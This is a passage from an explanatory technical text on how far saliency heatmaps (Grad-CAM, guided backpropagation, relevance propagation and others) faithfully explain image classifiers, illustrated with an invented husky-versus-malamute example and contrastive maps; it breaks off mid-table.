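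Grad-CAM favoured the part of the picture that the network used, but it also marked objects that could not have affected the answer, and a reader could not tell from the map which objects those were. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to ordinary networks, whose weights are unlikely to differ so sharply between the top and bottom of the picture.

Less faithful maps can look better. Draelos and Carin asked online workers to compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 combinations of picture and class, from a ResNet they had modified so that the two methods would differ. For most classes, the workers found the Grad-CAM maps bigger, smoother and more focused on the labelled object. For dogs, 53% of the answers favoured Grad-CAM's focus and 26% favoured HiResCAM's. Someone choosing a method by how well its maps fit the object might therefore choose Grad-CAM, although it is less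 faithful to the model.

The distortion can also make a sound calculation look wrong. In examples from chest CT scans, Grad-CAM placed the evidence for lung abnormalities on the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM placed it in the lungs. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with an annotated object should never be used to test whether an explanation is correct. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) similarly argues that a faithful map will get a poor overlap score if the classifier relies on an object's surroundings.

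### Randomising the weights

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when someone destroys what it has learned. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a test:

1. Draw the map for one target class with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers, and draw the map for the same picture and class again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
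4. In a separate run, randomise one layer at a time and leave the others as they were. This shows which layers the map depends on.
5. Compare each new map with the original by a numerical measure, such as the correlation between their rankings of the pixels, as well as by eye.

A second version of the test used shuffled training labels, which a network could learn only by memorising them. A copy of the network was trained until it got more than 95% of these labels right, and its maps were then compared with those of a network trained on the true labels.

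Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which gets its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation, also failed. More recent methods can fail too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that after three layers near the end of VGG16 were randomised, maps from SplitLRP, one of the paper's methods, still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals.

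After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. But the signs of the scores were scrambled. The rank correlation fell to about zero almost immediately when the signs were kept, and stayed much higher when they were dropped. The watermark study also dropped the signs, so for integrated gradients at least, it may have discarded the part of the map that depends most on the network.

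Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a sound method can fail the test. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network could reasonably do the same. The two maps would then match because of the picture, whether or not the method is sound. Many ImageNet photographs also have a single object in the middle.

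To get around this, Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one that belonged to a chosen group of classes. In their examples, the trained network's maps covered just the espresso, while those from a random network covered both halves. This was true of plain gradients and of Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test. They conclude that a careful version of the test may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones. However, they tested only two methods and relied on example pictures.

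The objection does more to defend the method than to help someone explain a single error. If the heatmap from a network with random weights also highlights the husky's face, the heatmap's position on that photograph is not evidence of what the trained network learned, whether the method or the photograph caused the overlap. Repeating the comparison on a picture with the husky on one side and an unrelated object on the other would be more informative.

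### Removing and restoring pixels

Randomisation tests whether a map depends on the network. It doesn't test whether the pixels that the map marks affect the output. For that, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two tests, called deletion and insertion:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
2. For deletion, replace the pixels with a plain colour in that order, a few at a time. After each step, run the network and record the probability of the target class.
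3. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and calculate the area under the curve. If the map is good, the probability drops quickly and the area is small.
4. For insertion, start from a heavily blurred copy and restore the original pixels in the same order. This time a good map gives a large area.

The area means little by itself, so it helps to repeat the test with the pixels in random order. For the malamute map, the deletion results might look like this:

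| Order of removal | 0% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the map | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Random | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Deletion can mislead when classes are similar, because it usually tracks the probability and not the logit. Suppose covering the face lowers the logits of all three sled-dog classes by 2, and every other class is still far below. The gaps between the three logits haven't changed, so the probability of "malamute" stays at 0.52. The face would seem not to matter, even though all three logits depended on it. Recording the malamute logit as well would reveal the drop.

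A more general problem is that a picture with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that restoring an oval patch on a plain background may lead the network to classify it as a balloon. They used a blurred background for insertion to reduce this risk. For deletion they kept the plain colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

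In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found that the way patches are removed can determine the result. They tested a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When they replaced patches with black, the deletion area was 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for a random order, so the map seemed barely better than random. When they instead left the brightness values unchanged and had the network omit the patches from its calculations, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. They think the black patches, which were darker than anything in the test scans, disrupted the network whichever parts of the scan they covered.

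*ROAR* is a variant that avoids unfamiliar pictures by retraining the network on pictures with the marked pixels removed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced ROAR, argues that without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy drops because information was lost or because the pictures look strange. But *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) points out that ROAR evaluates the retrained network, not the one that made the prediction. ROAR therefore can't diagnose a particular error, which the retrained network may not make. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that ROAR favours blurry maps.

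Deletion and insertion are also biased. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that different tests often rank the same methods differently, and that a deliberately wrong method called Fake-CAM can outperform leading methods on existing measures. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), maps from a completely randomised network did slightly better on deletion than maps of random noise, so beating a random order is weak evidence that a map reflects the model. A stricter test would compare the map's order with one from an edge detector or a randomised network's map.

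### What each test allows a reader to conclude

| Test passed | Conclusion it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weight randomisation | The method's maps depend on the network's weights | Whether the network used the marked area |
| Label randomisation | The maps depend on the labels the network learned | Whether the network used the marked area |
| Deletion | Covering the marked pixels lowers the target class's score | Whether the lost feature or the replacement colour lowered it |
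| Insertion | The marked pixels are enough to restore the score from a given starting picture | Whether the network needed them in the original photograph |

Failing a randomisation test is more informative than passing one. If the maps hardly change under randomisation on pictures with several objects, the method is unsuitable for diagnosing errors. Grad-CAM passes, yet it marked the strip that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had cut off from the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats these tests as necessary but not sufficient. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) limits the conclusion from an insertion test to the particular sequence of altered pictures used.

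A method that does well on one test can fail another. Selvaraju and colleagues compared several methods with occlusion on 2,510 photographs to check whether they marked the patches whose removal changed the score. Guided Grad-CAM agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.261, although it fails the randomisation test. Plain Grad-CAM was just behind at 0.254. Both correlations are low, since perfect agreement would be 1.

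Published scores may not apply to misclassified pictures. For example, *What Pixels Are Enough?* ran its deletion test only on correctly classified pictures. To check the heatmap for a puzzling error, it is better to run deletion and insertion on that picture, with the predicted class as the target and more than one kind of replacement for the removed pixels.

Even a heatmap that clearly passes this check leaves much of the error unexplained. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of sheep in which a network detected a cow, and the heatmap for "cow" marks the one black sheep. If covering that sheep stopped the network from detecting a cow, this would confirm that the network relied on the sheep, but it wouldn't show whether the network responded to the colour, as Petsiuk and colleagues suspect, or to something else about the animal.

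## How a map of positive evidence hides what decided the answer

A heatmap can reflect a network's calculation exactly and still leave out what decided the answer. The following example is invented and has only two classes, Siberian husky and malamute. The photograph shows a husky with brown eyes. Malamutes have brown eyes and many huskies have blue ones, so suppose the network has learned to count brown eyes against "husky". Each logit is a plain sum of contributions from three parts of the picture, and the heatmap method reports these contributions without error:

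| Part of the picture | Husky | Malamute | Husky map, scaled | Malamute map, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 3.0 | 3.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Body | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Background | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Logit | 5.2 | 5.8 | | |

The malamute logit is 0.6 higher, so softmax gives malamute a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.6})$, or 0.65. The last two columns show each map divided by its own largest value, as software usually does before adding colour. Both maps then have a bright face, a fairly bright body and almost nothing on the background, so few readers could tell them apart, and neither map shows the 0.6 difference that decided the answer.

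The husky map also gives the wrong impression of what the face did. Without the face, both logits would be 2.2 and each breed would have a probability of 0.50. With the face, the husky's probability is 0.35. The face therefore raised the husky logit by 3.0 and still made "husky" less likely, because it raised the malamute logit by more. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call such a feature a weak positive contributor. Their condition is:

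$$1 < e^{\xi^{y}} < \mathbb{E}_{y^* \neq y}\left[e^{\xi^{y^*}}\right]$$

Here $\xi^{y}$ is the feature's contribution to the logit of class $y$, and the right-hand side is an average over the rival classes, weighted by their probabilities. The husky's face meets the condition, since $e^{3.0}$ is about 20 and $e^{3.6}$ about 37. Cai and colleagues proved that such a feature lowers the probability of its class even though it raises the logit.

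The face also contains more than one feature. Suppose its contributions divide like this:

| Feature of the face | Husky | Malamute |
|---|---|---|
| Markings | +4.5 | +3.0 |
| Eye colour | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The markings favoured husky, the correct answer, by 1.5, and the eye colour favoured malamute by 2.1. If the network had ignored the eyes, the logits would have been 6.7 for husky and 5.2 for malamute, giving husky a probability of 0.82. Ignoring the eyes only when scoring "husky" would have been enough for husky to win by 6.7 to 5.8, while ignoring them only when scoring "malamute" would have left the two breeds tied at 5.2. But the husky map shows only the face's total of 3.0, so the reader can't see that the eyes lowered the husky score by 1.5.

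Negative evidence can matter a great deal in real classifiers too. *Seeing Why* (2026) describes tests on two unusual image classifiers, one optical and one quantum, whose output divides exactly into contributions from single pixels. Deleting the pixels that counted most against the true class raised accuracy from 73.0% to 97.3% for the optical classifier and from 56.3% to 94.0% for the quantum one, so removing this negative evidence is usually enough to correct an error. But choosing those pixels required the correct label, which means the deletions pushed every picture towards its true class. The result therefore doesn't prove that negative evidence caused each of the original errors.

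### Five steps that remove information

Common heatmap methods lose the deciding evidence at different points. The third and fourth rows of this table are for a map fine enough to give the husky's eyes their own cell.

| Step | Methods that take it | Effect on the invented husky |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one logit alone | Plain gradients, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, relevance propagation and integrated gradients, as people usually run them | The husky map leaves out everything that raised the malamute logit to 5.8 |
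| Summing over channels | Grad-CAM, HiResCAM | +4.5 and −1.5 become 3.0 |
| Discarding negative values | Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, some forms of relevance propagation | The eyes' −1.5 becomes 0, the same as empty background |
| Taking absolute values | Plain gradients, in most uses | The eyes' −1.5 becomes 1.5, the same as evidence for husky |
| Rescaling each map | Most software that displays heatmaps | 3.0 and 3.6 both become 1.00 |

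A single method often combines several of these steps. Herdt and Otero Baguer extracted the features that most support a class by starting from that class's score before softmax, averaging the contributions over the channels and setting negative results to zero. Their finding that noses, eyes and ears support both "malamute" and "husky" therefore covers only positive evidence, and an eye colour that counted against "husky" could not have appeared among the husky features.

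Grad-CAM adds up its channels before it applies ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero. The total on the husky's face is already positive, so ReLU removes nothing there, and leaving it out would not reveal the eye colour.

Researchers disagree about which output a map should explain. According to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), the field has no clear rule for choosing between logits and probabilities. In its tests, Grad-CAM-family methods did better with probabilities, while integration-based methods did better with logits. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) say a main reason maps highlight relevant and irrelevant features alike is that they explain single logits. In their tests, comparing maps across several classes improved 18 methods on 7 types of network by up to a factor of two on standard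 benchmarks.

Most of these steps are reasonable if the purpose is to find the object. Selvaraju and colleagues tried a version of Grad-CAM that used the absolute value of every gradient, so that evidence against a class looked like evidence for it. The error in locating objects on ImageNet fell by about 1.5 percentage points. They cautioned that this test is a poor measure of how well the method tells classes apart, because most ImageNet pictures show objects of only one class. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026), a study of where people look while they listen to speech, discards negative values on the grounds that researchers generally consider them unreliable, then scales the rest to sum to one. The study also tested versions that kept the negative values, which predicted people's gaze less well.

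But evidence against a class often lies on the object too. In one example, Cai and colleagues removed the 90% of a picture's features that integrated gradients scored highest. The remaining features mostly had negative scores, and they overlapped the object enough to make it recognizable. They explain that classes often share features. A feature that is better evidence for a rival class can receive a negative score even though it belongs to the labelled object, as the husky's brown eyes do. The negative values may therefore be the most useful part of the map for understanding why a network confused two classes.

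### Changing every map without changing any answer

Explaining one logit alone has a deeper problem, which follows from the fact that only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities. Let $g(x)$ be any function of the image $x$, and add it to the logit of every class:

$$\frac{e^{y^c + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{y^j + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{y^c}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_j e^{y^j}} = \frac{e^{y^c}}{\sum_j e^{y^j}} = p_c$$

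The factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels, so every probability stays the same for every picture. The gradient of each logit does change:

$$\frac{\partial\,(y^c + g)}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}$$

The second term is the same for all classes and depends only on $g$, which can be anything. Two networks can therefore give identical answers for every picture but have completely different logit maps. Grad-CAM has the same problem, because its channel weights are averages of such gradients.

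Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, proved a version for the maps themselves. They showed that adding any grid of numbers to the HiResCAM map of every class leaves the prediction unchanged. For the invented husky, one could take 3.0 from the face and give it to the background in both maps:

| Part of the picture | Husky | Malamute | Malamute minus husky |
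|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Body | 2.0 | 2.1 | +0.1 |
| Background | 3.2 | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| Logit | 5.2 | 5.8 | +0.6 |

Both logits and the probability of 0.65 are the same as before. But the husky map now highlights the background and leaves the face blank, so a reader would probably blame the error on the snow. The last column would be the same for the original maps, so the next section turns to contrastive maps.

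*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard ImageNet network. The researchers altered the network without changing its probabilities. Maps that explained its logits then highlighted the upper left corner whatever class the network predicted, while maps that explained its probabilities stayed the same. The alteration was deliberate, but a related paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), points out that two separate training runs could in principle produce the same kind of difference.

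Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) used the proof to conclude, in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". They were left to explain why the gradients of a logit so often highlight the object in ordinary networks if those gradients can be anything.

They suggested that a logit also works as a rough measure of how typical a picture is of its class. If all classes are equally common, one can read $e^{y^c}$ as proportional to the probability of seeing this picture among pictures of class $c$. A map of the husky logit would then mark whatever makes the photograph look typical of huskies, including everything huskies share with malamutes. The choice between the breeds depends on the difference between their logits, which neither breed's map shows.

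Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one network normally and three with an extra term in the training objective. Two of the extra terms made the logits a better measure of typicality, and the third made them a worse one. They then deleted the pixels that each network's own gradients marked as least relevant and measured how much accuracy remained. The two networks whose logits measured typicality better kept the most accuracy, and the one whose logits measured it worse kept the least, as the hypothesis predicts. Srinivas and Fleuret also used all four sets of maps to delete pixels for the ordinary network. It kept more accuracy with maps from the two better networks than with its own. So a map can do well on a deletion test because it marks the object, even if it comes from a different network.

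They advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers and recommend that deletion tests record probabilities or accuracy instead of logits. For the misclassified husky, it is still worth recording both the logit and the probability, as the previous section suggested, because a fall in the logit means that the network used the face, whereas an unchanged probability means that the face did not help it choose between the breeds.

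Replacing the logit with the probability or the training loss removes the ambiguity caused by a shift shared by all the logits, but it doesn't make gradients reliable. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss can change its gradients greatly while hardly changing its value. The loss gradients are also close to zero when a network is very confident, so noise can easily dominate them.

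The proof shows what is possible, but an ordinary husky classifier is unlikely to assign 3.0 of shared evidence to an empty background. However, evidence shared by the two leading classes is enough to make a map misleading, even if the other 998 ImageNet classes don't share it. Thick fur and pointed ears help a network distinguish both huskies and malamutes from teapots, so training is likely to place a lot of shared evidence on the dog.

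### What guided backpropagation leaves out

Some methods discard negative values at every layer and not only at the end. Guided backpropagation, which the previous section described as a variant of the plain gradient, is the best-known example. Like the plain gradient, it sends a signal backwards from the target logit to the pixels. At each ReLU unit on the way, the rules differ:

- **Plain gradient:** the signal stops if the unit was inactive when the network processed the picture.
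- **Deconvolution:** the signal stops if the signal itself is negative.
- **Guided backpropagation:** the signal stops in either case.

In the invented example, a unit that detects brown eyes would receive a negative signal from the husky logit. Guided backpropagation would set that signal to zero, so the eye pixels would receive no signal through this unit. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) warn in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the method can therefore miss inputs that count against the output. It can also miss some positive evidence. If a pale patch in the eye kept the brown-eye unit's activation low, it would support "husky", but its influence would also pass through the negative signal that guided backpropagation sets to zero.

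Shrikumar and colleagues note that Guided Grad-CAM inherits this problem. The maps that Selvaraju and colleagues made with it for VGG-16's errors could therefore show something in the picture that resembled the predicted class, but were poorly suited to showing what counted against the true class.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation produces unusually clear images. They began with a small network with one convolutional layer and random weights. The filters that respond to a patch of the picture tend to resemble that patch slightly, since a filter responds when its pattern points in roughly the same direction as the patch. The plain gradient adds these filters with random positive and negative weights, so the result is noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive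 weights, so the slight resemblances add up. With enough filters, the sum for each patch looks like the patch, and the whole map looks like the photograph. The target class makes almost no difference, because any large set of positive weights gives nearly the same sum.

In a trained network, the recovery is only partial. The trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges, so the background tends to disappear and the object remains. Nie and colleagues found that this filtering hardly depends on the class. They compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, and the maps differed much more on average with plain gradients than with guided backpropagation.

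They also altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that a person would not notice, which made VGG-16 label it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient changed substantially, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same and still showed a neatly outlined panda. This is one way a wrong answer can come with a convincing heatmap, and the map here contains almost no information about the error.

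*Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps* (2025), the first version of the paper by Walter and colleagues, measures how weakly these maps depend on the class. The researchers joined four ImageNet pictures into a square and drew a map for each picture's class, using the network ResNet-50. A map that ignored the class would put about 25% of its importance in the correct quarter. Guided backpropagation put 35% there, and Grad-CAM put 72%.

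Layer-wise relevance propagation has a related weakness in the versions that pass back only positive relevance. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed that each layer in these versions multiplies the relevance scores by a table of numbers that are never negative. Repeated multiplication of this kind makes different starting points converge. Suppose each layer passes two-thirds of a unit's relevance to one unit below and one-third to another, and that two classes start from opposite units:

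| Layers passed | First unit's share, class A | First unit's share, class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

After a few more layers, the two classes would have practically the same map. Sixt and colleagues used one of these versions to draw maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a picture classified by VGG-16. The maps' values ran from 0 to 1, and the total difference between the two maps was 0.000371. Of the methods with modified backward rules that they tested, only Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT avoided the problem. It lets positive and negative contributions influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT's maps converged too. Discarding negative signals can therefore remove the difference between the classes as well as the evidence against one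 of them.

### Maps that keep the sign

One proposed fix is for software to keep the signs and colour evidence for a class red and evidence against it blue. This recovers information that an ordinary heatmap lacks. *IECLA* (2026), a paper on emotions in images, observes that heatmaps can be good at finding the relevant regions but still be unable to represent opposing evidence.

Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, show a signed map for an actual error, a photograph of a parachute that VGG19 labelled "balloon". Their method replaces one small patch at a time with plausible alternatives from a generative model, and compares the class's probability with and without the original patch:

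$$\log \frac{p(\text{class} \mid \text{whole picture})}{p(\text{class} \mid \text{picture without the patch})}$$

A positive result means the patch supports the class, and a negative result means it counts against the class. On the map for "balloon", the orange fabric was red and the ropes were blue. Yi and colleagues explain that the fabric looks like part of a balloon, while balloons don't have such ropes. An ordinary heatmap would have shown only the fabric. The signed map also shows that the ropes counted against "balloon", but with too little weight to change the network's answer.

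The parachute is a favourable case because the positive and negative evidence lie in different places. When they lie in the same place, a signed map shows only their sum. The husky's face totals +3.0, so it would be solid red. Occlusion maps are also signed, and their values depend on the patch size. Covering the whole face would lower the husky logit by 3.0, while covering only the eyes would raise it by 1.5.

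Cancellation can be complete. If the eye colour had contributed −4.5, the face would have a total of zero and would look as irrelevant as an empty sky. *READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video classifiers, makes this point about signed sums in general. A location can score low because it contains no evidence or because its evidence cancels, and the sum can't distinguish the two. *READ* measures the cancellation by dividing the size of the signed sum by the sum of the sizes. For the husky's face, with markings and eye colour as the two terms, this would be:

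$$\frac{|4.5 - 1.5|}{4.5 + 1.5} = 0.5$$

For the malamute map the ratio would be 1, because both features of the face support "malamute". From the difference, a reader could tell that the husky logit contains a conflict. However, *READ* multiplies each score by the square of the ratio, which makes conflicted locations fainter. The husky's face would fall from 3.0 to 0.75 and become dimmer than the body. That may give a cleaner map, but it would hide the place where the error arose. Displaying the ratio itself would be better for diagnosis.

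Shrikumar and colleagues deal with cancellation by keeping separate positive and negative totals as they work back through the network. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) lists other methods that treat the two separately, including versions of relevance propagation. Separate totals would preserve the −1.5 in the invented example. But Sixt and colleagues found that relevance propagation with its most common settings for negative relevance still converged towards a single map, and that stronger settings made the maps noisy.

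Using probabilities instead of logits helps in the two-class example. The face lowers the husky's probability from 0.50 to 0.35, so Yi and colleagues' formula scores it −0.34 for "husky" and +0.26 for "malamute". The face would correctly be blue on the husky map. This advantage can disappear when there are many classes. Yi and colleagues show a photograph of a snow leopard in which the face supports both the network's first and second choices. The face can raise the probability of both because it takes probability away from the other classes. A husky's face would probably do the same for several sled dog breeds at once, and would be red on each of their maps.

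### Grad-CAM's own map of negative evidence

Selvaraju and colleagues proposed a signed variant of Grad-CAM, which they call a counterfactual explanation. It is meant to mark the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the target class. They reversed the sign of every gradient and left the other steps unchanged:

$$L^c_{\text{neg}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k (-\alpha_k^c) A^k\right) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(-\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

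The second form is the ordinary channel sum with its sign reversed, so it shows exactly the cells that Grad-CAM's ReLU would have set to zero, and no cell can be bright on both maps. Within each cell, positive and negative channel contributions cancel in the sum before the sign is reversed.

For the invented husky, with "husky" as the target and one cell for each part of the picture, the two maps would be:

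| Part of the picture | Channel sum | Grad-CAM | Negated map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Body | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Background | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The negated map is blank, although the eye colour lowered the husky logit by 1.5, which was enough to make malamute win. A reader would conclude that nothing in the picture counted against "husky". The map would be even worse if the background had contributed −0.2, because the background would then be the only visible part and rescaling would make it bright red. Removing the background would raise the husky logit only from 4.8 to 5.0, and malamute would still win.

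The negated map works better when the evidence in a cell is mostly negative. Suppose one cell in a close-up covers an eye and a little fur, with +0.4 from the markings and −1.5 from the eye colour. The sum is −1.1, so the eye would show up. In the VGG-16 network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to a square 16 pixels wide. An eye might fill such a square in a close-up, but not in a photograph of the whole dog.

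A simple way to keep the channels from cancelling is to make two maps, one adding the channels with positive weights and the other adding those with negative weights. If markings and eye colour have channels of their own, the husky's face would then have 4.5 on the positive map and 1.5 on the negative map. The negative map would show that something on the face counted against "husky", but only a map split by feature could show that it was the eyes.

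## Comparing the predicted class with its rivals

In Rudin's example, the heatmaps of a dog photograph for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, which is a reason not to explain any answer with a single map. Rudin attributes the similarity to the tendency of heatmaps to highlight edges, which don't change with the class, and adds that the maps could be identical even if the model were always wrong.

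This is one picture, picked to make a point, but it is easy to make the same comparison for a picture that one's own network got wrong:

1. Draw the maps for the predicted class, the true class and the next few most probable classes. Use the same method and layer for all of them, keep the negative values, and put every map on the same colour scale.
2. Measure how far the maps overlap.
3. Draw a contrastive map, which is a heatmap of what favours one class over one or more rivals. For an error, the most useful comparison is usually between the predicted class and the true one.
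4. Blur the areas that the contrastive map marks, and check whether the gap between the two logits shrinks.

### How far the maps overlap

*CASE* turned the second step into a test of heatmap methods. For each picture, the researchers drew maps for the network's two most probable classes, took the brightest 5% of pixels in each, and calculated what share of those pixels the maps had in common. A method passes if its median overlap is significantly below 50%. This is a very lenient threshold, since two random selections would share only about 5%.

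They tried Grad-CAM, four of its relatives and their own method, also called CASE, on four networks trained on ImageNet:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
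| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |

For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the one-sided test gave a p-value of 1, which means the overlap was clearly above half.

DenseNet's good results depend on which layer is used to draw the heatmaps. The researchers first used its last convolution, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class. When they switched to the normalisation layer just before the classifier, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed. The last convolution supplies 32 of the 1,920 channels that DenseNet-201 passes to its classifier, so maps from that layer differ more between classes but leave out most of the evidence. The later layer is better for diagnosing an error, even though most methods fail the test there.

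Failing the test doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful. In the invented husky example, both maps showed the network's calculation exactly, and both were brightest on the face. The top two classes are often similar, so a faithful method may well mark the same spot for both. The test is also coarse. On a Grad-CAM map of 7 by 7 cells, 5% of the picture is about two and a half cells, so the result depends mainly on whether the two brightest spots coincide. But when the overlap is high, comparing the two maps won't show why one class beat the other.

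### Deriving a contrast from the softmax

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, start from the observation that people who ask why a picture got a certain label usually want to know why it didn't get another one. Their answer is to take the map for one class and subtract a weighted average of the maps for all the others:

$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\, \phi^s \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{e^{y^s}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{y^k}}$$

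Here $\phi^t$ is the ordinary map for the target class $t$, $\phi^s$ is the map for a rival $s$, and $y^s$ is that rival's logit. The weights $\alpha_s$ are a softmax over the rivals' logits, excluding the target class. They add up to 1, and a rival with a higher logit gets a larger weight.

The weights may look arbitrary, but they follow from the softmax function. If the target's own logit rises slightly, or a rival's does, the target's probability changes at these rates:

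$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial y^t} = p_t(1-p_t) \qquad \frac{\partial p_t}{\partial y^s} = -p_t\,p_s$$

Now let $x$ be any pixel or activation. It affects the probability through all the logits at once, so the chain rule adds up the effects:

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x} = p_t(1-p_t)\frac{\partial y^t}{\partial x} - \sum_{s \neq t} p_t\,p_s \frac{\partial y^s}{\partial x} = p_t(1-p_t)\left[\frac{\partial y^t}{\partial x} - \sum_{s \neq t} \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}\frac{\partial y^s}{\partial x}\right]$$

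The fraction $p_s/(1-p_t)$ equals $\alpha_s$, the rival's share of the probability not assigned to the target. The expression in square brackets is therefore the weighted contrast of the gradients. The factor in front of it is the same across the whole image, so it changes the map's strength but not its pattern.

The result also applies to Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, because that map is a sum of gradients multiplied by activations. One backward pass from the probability, instead of the logit, gives the same pattern as computing a thousand maps and subtracting them. Anything added equally to every class's map cancels, because the weights add up to 1. This removes the ambiguity of single-logit maps, which could be completely different for two networks with identical predictions.

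For the invented husky, which had logits of 5.2 for husky and 5.8 for malamute, suppose there is a third class, Samoyed, with a logit of 4.8. Malamute is the target. The rivals' weights are then 0.60 for husky and 0.40 for Samoyed:

| Part of the picture | Malamute | Husky | Samoyed | Weighted contrast for malamute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | +0.80 |
| Body | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.02 |
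| Background | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.06 |
| Total | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.8 | +0.76 |

For example, the calculation for the face is 3.6 − (0.60 × 3.0 + 0.40 × 2.5) = 0.80. The body is more than half as bright as the face in the ordinary malamute map, but the contrast shows that it contributed almost nothing to malamute's lead, because all three breeds got about the same evidence from it.

The map for the true class, husky, changes even more. The weights are 0.73 for malamute and 0.27 for Samoyed, and the contrast is −0.30 for the face, −0.13 for the body and +0.10 for the background. The face was the brightest part of the ordinary husky map, but compared with the rivals it counted against "husky".

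Wang and Wang show a similar reversal in a photograph of a seabird. Their network gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.731 and "black-footed albatross" 0.221. They then blurred the areas that the albatross map scored as negative, which should make "albatross" more likely. The albatross probability fell below 0.05 when they used the plain Grad-CAM map, but rose to 0.835 when they used the weighted version. Their figure labels the bird an albatross, which would make the network's top prediction wrong, but Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) report in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* that this label is a mistake.

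### Subtracting the average rival or the strongest one

Earlier contrastive methods used simpler subtractions. Mean contrast subtracts the plain average of all the other classes' maps, and max contrast subtracts only the map of the rival with the highest logit. With three breeds, the choice makes little difference to where the map is brightest:

| Part of the picture | Mean contrast | Max contrast | Weighted contrast |
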